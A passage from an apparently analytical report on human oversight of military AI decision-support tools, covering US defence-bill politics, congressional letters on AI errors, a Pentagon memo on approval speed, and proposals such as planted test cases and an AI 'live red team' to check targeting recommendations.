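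New rules could come through the 2027 defence bill. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, write that senators have taken steps to restrict how the Pentagon develops and uses AI, but that important gaps remain in protecting civilians. According to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, the House narrowly passed its version of the bill in July. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version the same month to protest the war with Iran, and it had not advanced by the time Congress adjourned at the end of September.

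The September hearing mentioned at the start of this report was held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body that examines human rights questions but can't pass legislation. Oliverio reports that witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI supports. The evidence on reliance supports that warning, though approval can still be valuable when the person has the time and information to say no.

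In a September letter reported in *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026), Democrats expressed concern that the Pentagon had put adoption ahead of governance and that faulty operations may have resulted. In late October, Democratic Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia wrote to the White House asking for a briefing on the president's use of chatbots, including any past incidents. They cited the Chinese ship and the school in Minab, but *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (The Korea Times, 2026) notes that neither case establishes a role for Grok, the chatbot the president reportedly used. As members of the House minority, Raskin and Garcia can't compel a briefing.

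### Does heavier review cost too much speed?

The objection to all these checks is that an enemy won't wait for them. Hegseth applied this reasoning to defences against drones in a memo of September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Lawyers should finish weapon reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. This is sensible for a base already under attack, where a late approval can kill soldiers, as a faulty system can.

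However, many of these checks don't delay any decision in combat. A test before fielding delays the purchase by some weeks, and logs take none of the analyst's time. Adding ten planted cases to every 1,000 would take about 12 minutes, even with the slower review screen described earlier. The memo also allows time-limited interim approvals, which would work for decision-support tools too. An army could let analysts use a new tool to sort routine footage while it tests whether the same analysts can use the tool safely for targeting.

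Reviewing each target individually slows operations. According to an article in War on the Rocks, 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision, and armed forces can't keep their present form of oversight at that pace. The figure applies to a single commander who approves every strike in turn. A cell with several reviewers has longer for each target, but the commander who gives final approval may not.

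The article proposes using AI for oversight as well. A second system would act as a "live red team", challenging each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. For example, it could warn a commander that a lawful target is taking part in secret ceasefire talks. The decision would still be hard, but it would be better informed. The article also argues that restraint holds alliances together and sustains public support, so careful oversight may itself bring a military advantage.

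The proposal is promising, but, like Palantir's new checks in Maven, it could give people a second tool to over-rely on. The article acknowledges that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saves. Before adopting such a red team, an armed force could run the team test with and without it to see whether it helps people catch more planted errors.

How much a delay matters also depends on the target. A mobile launcher may leave within ten minutes, before a commander can get a second image. A building that has been on a target list for years can usually wait another day, unless the plan depends on hitting all the targets at once.
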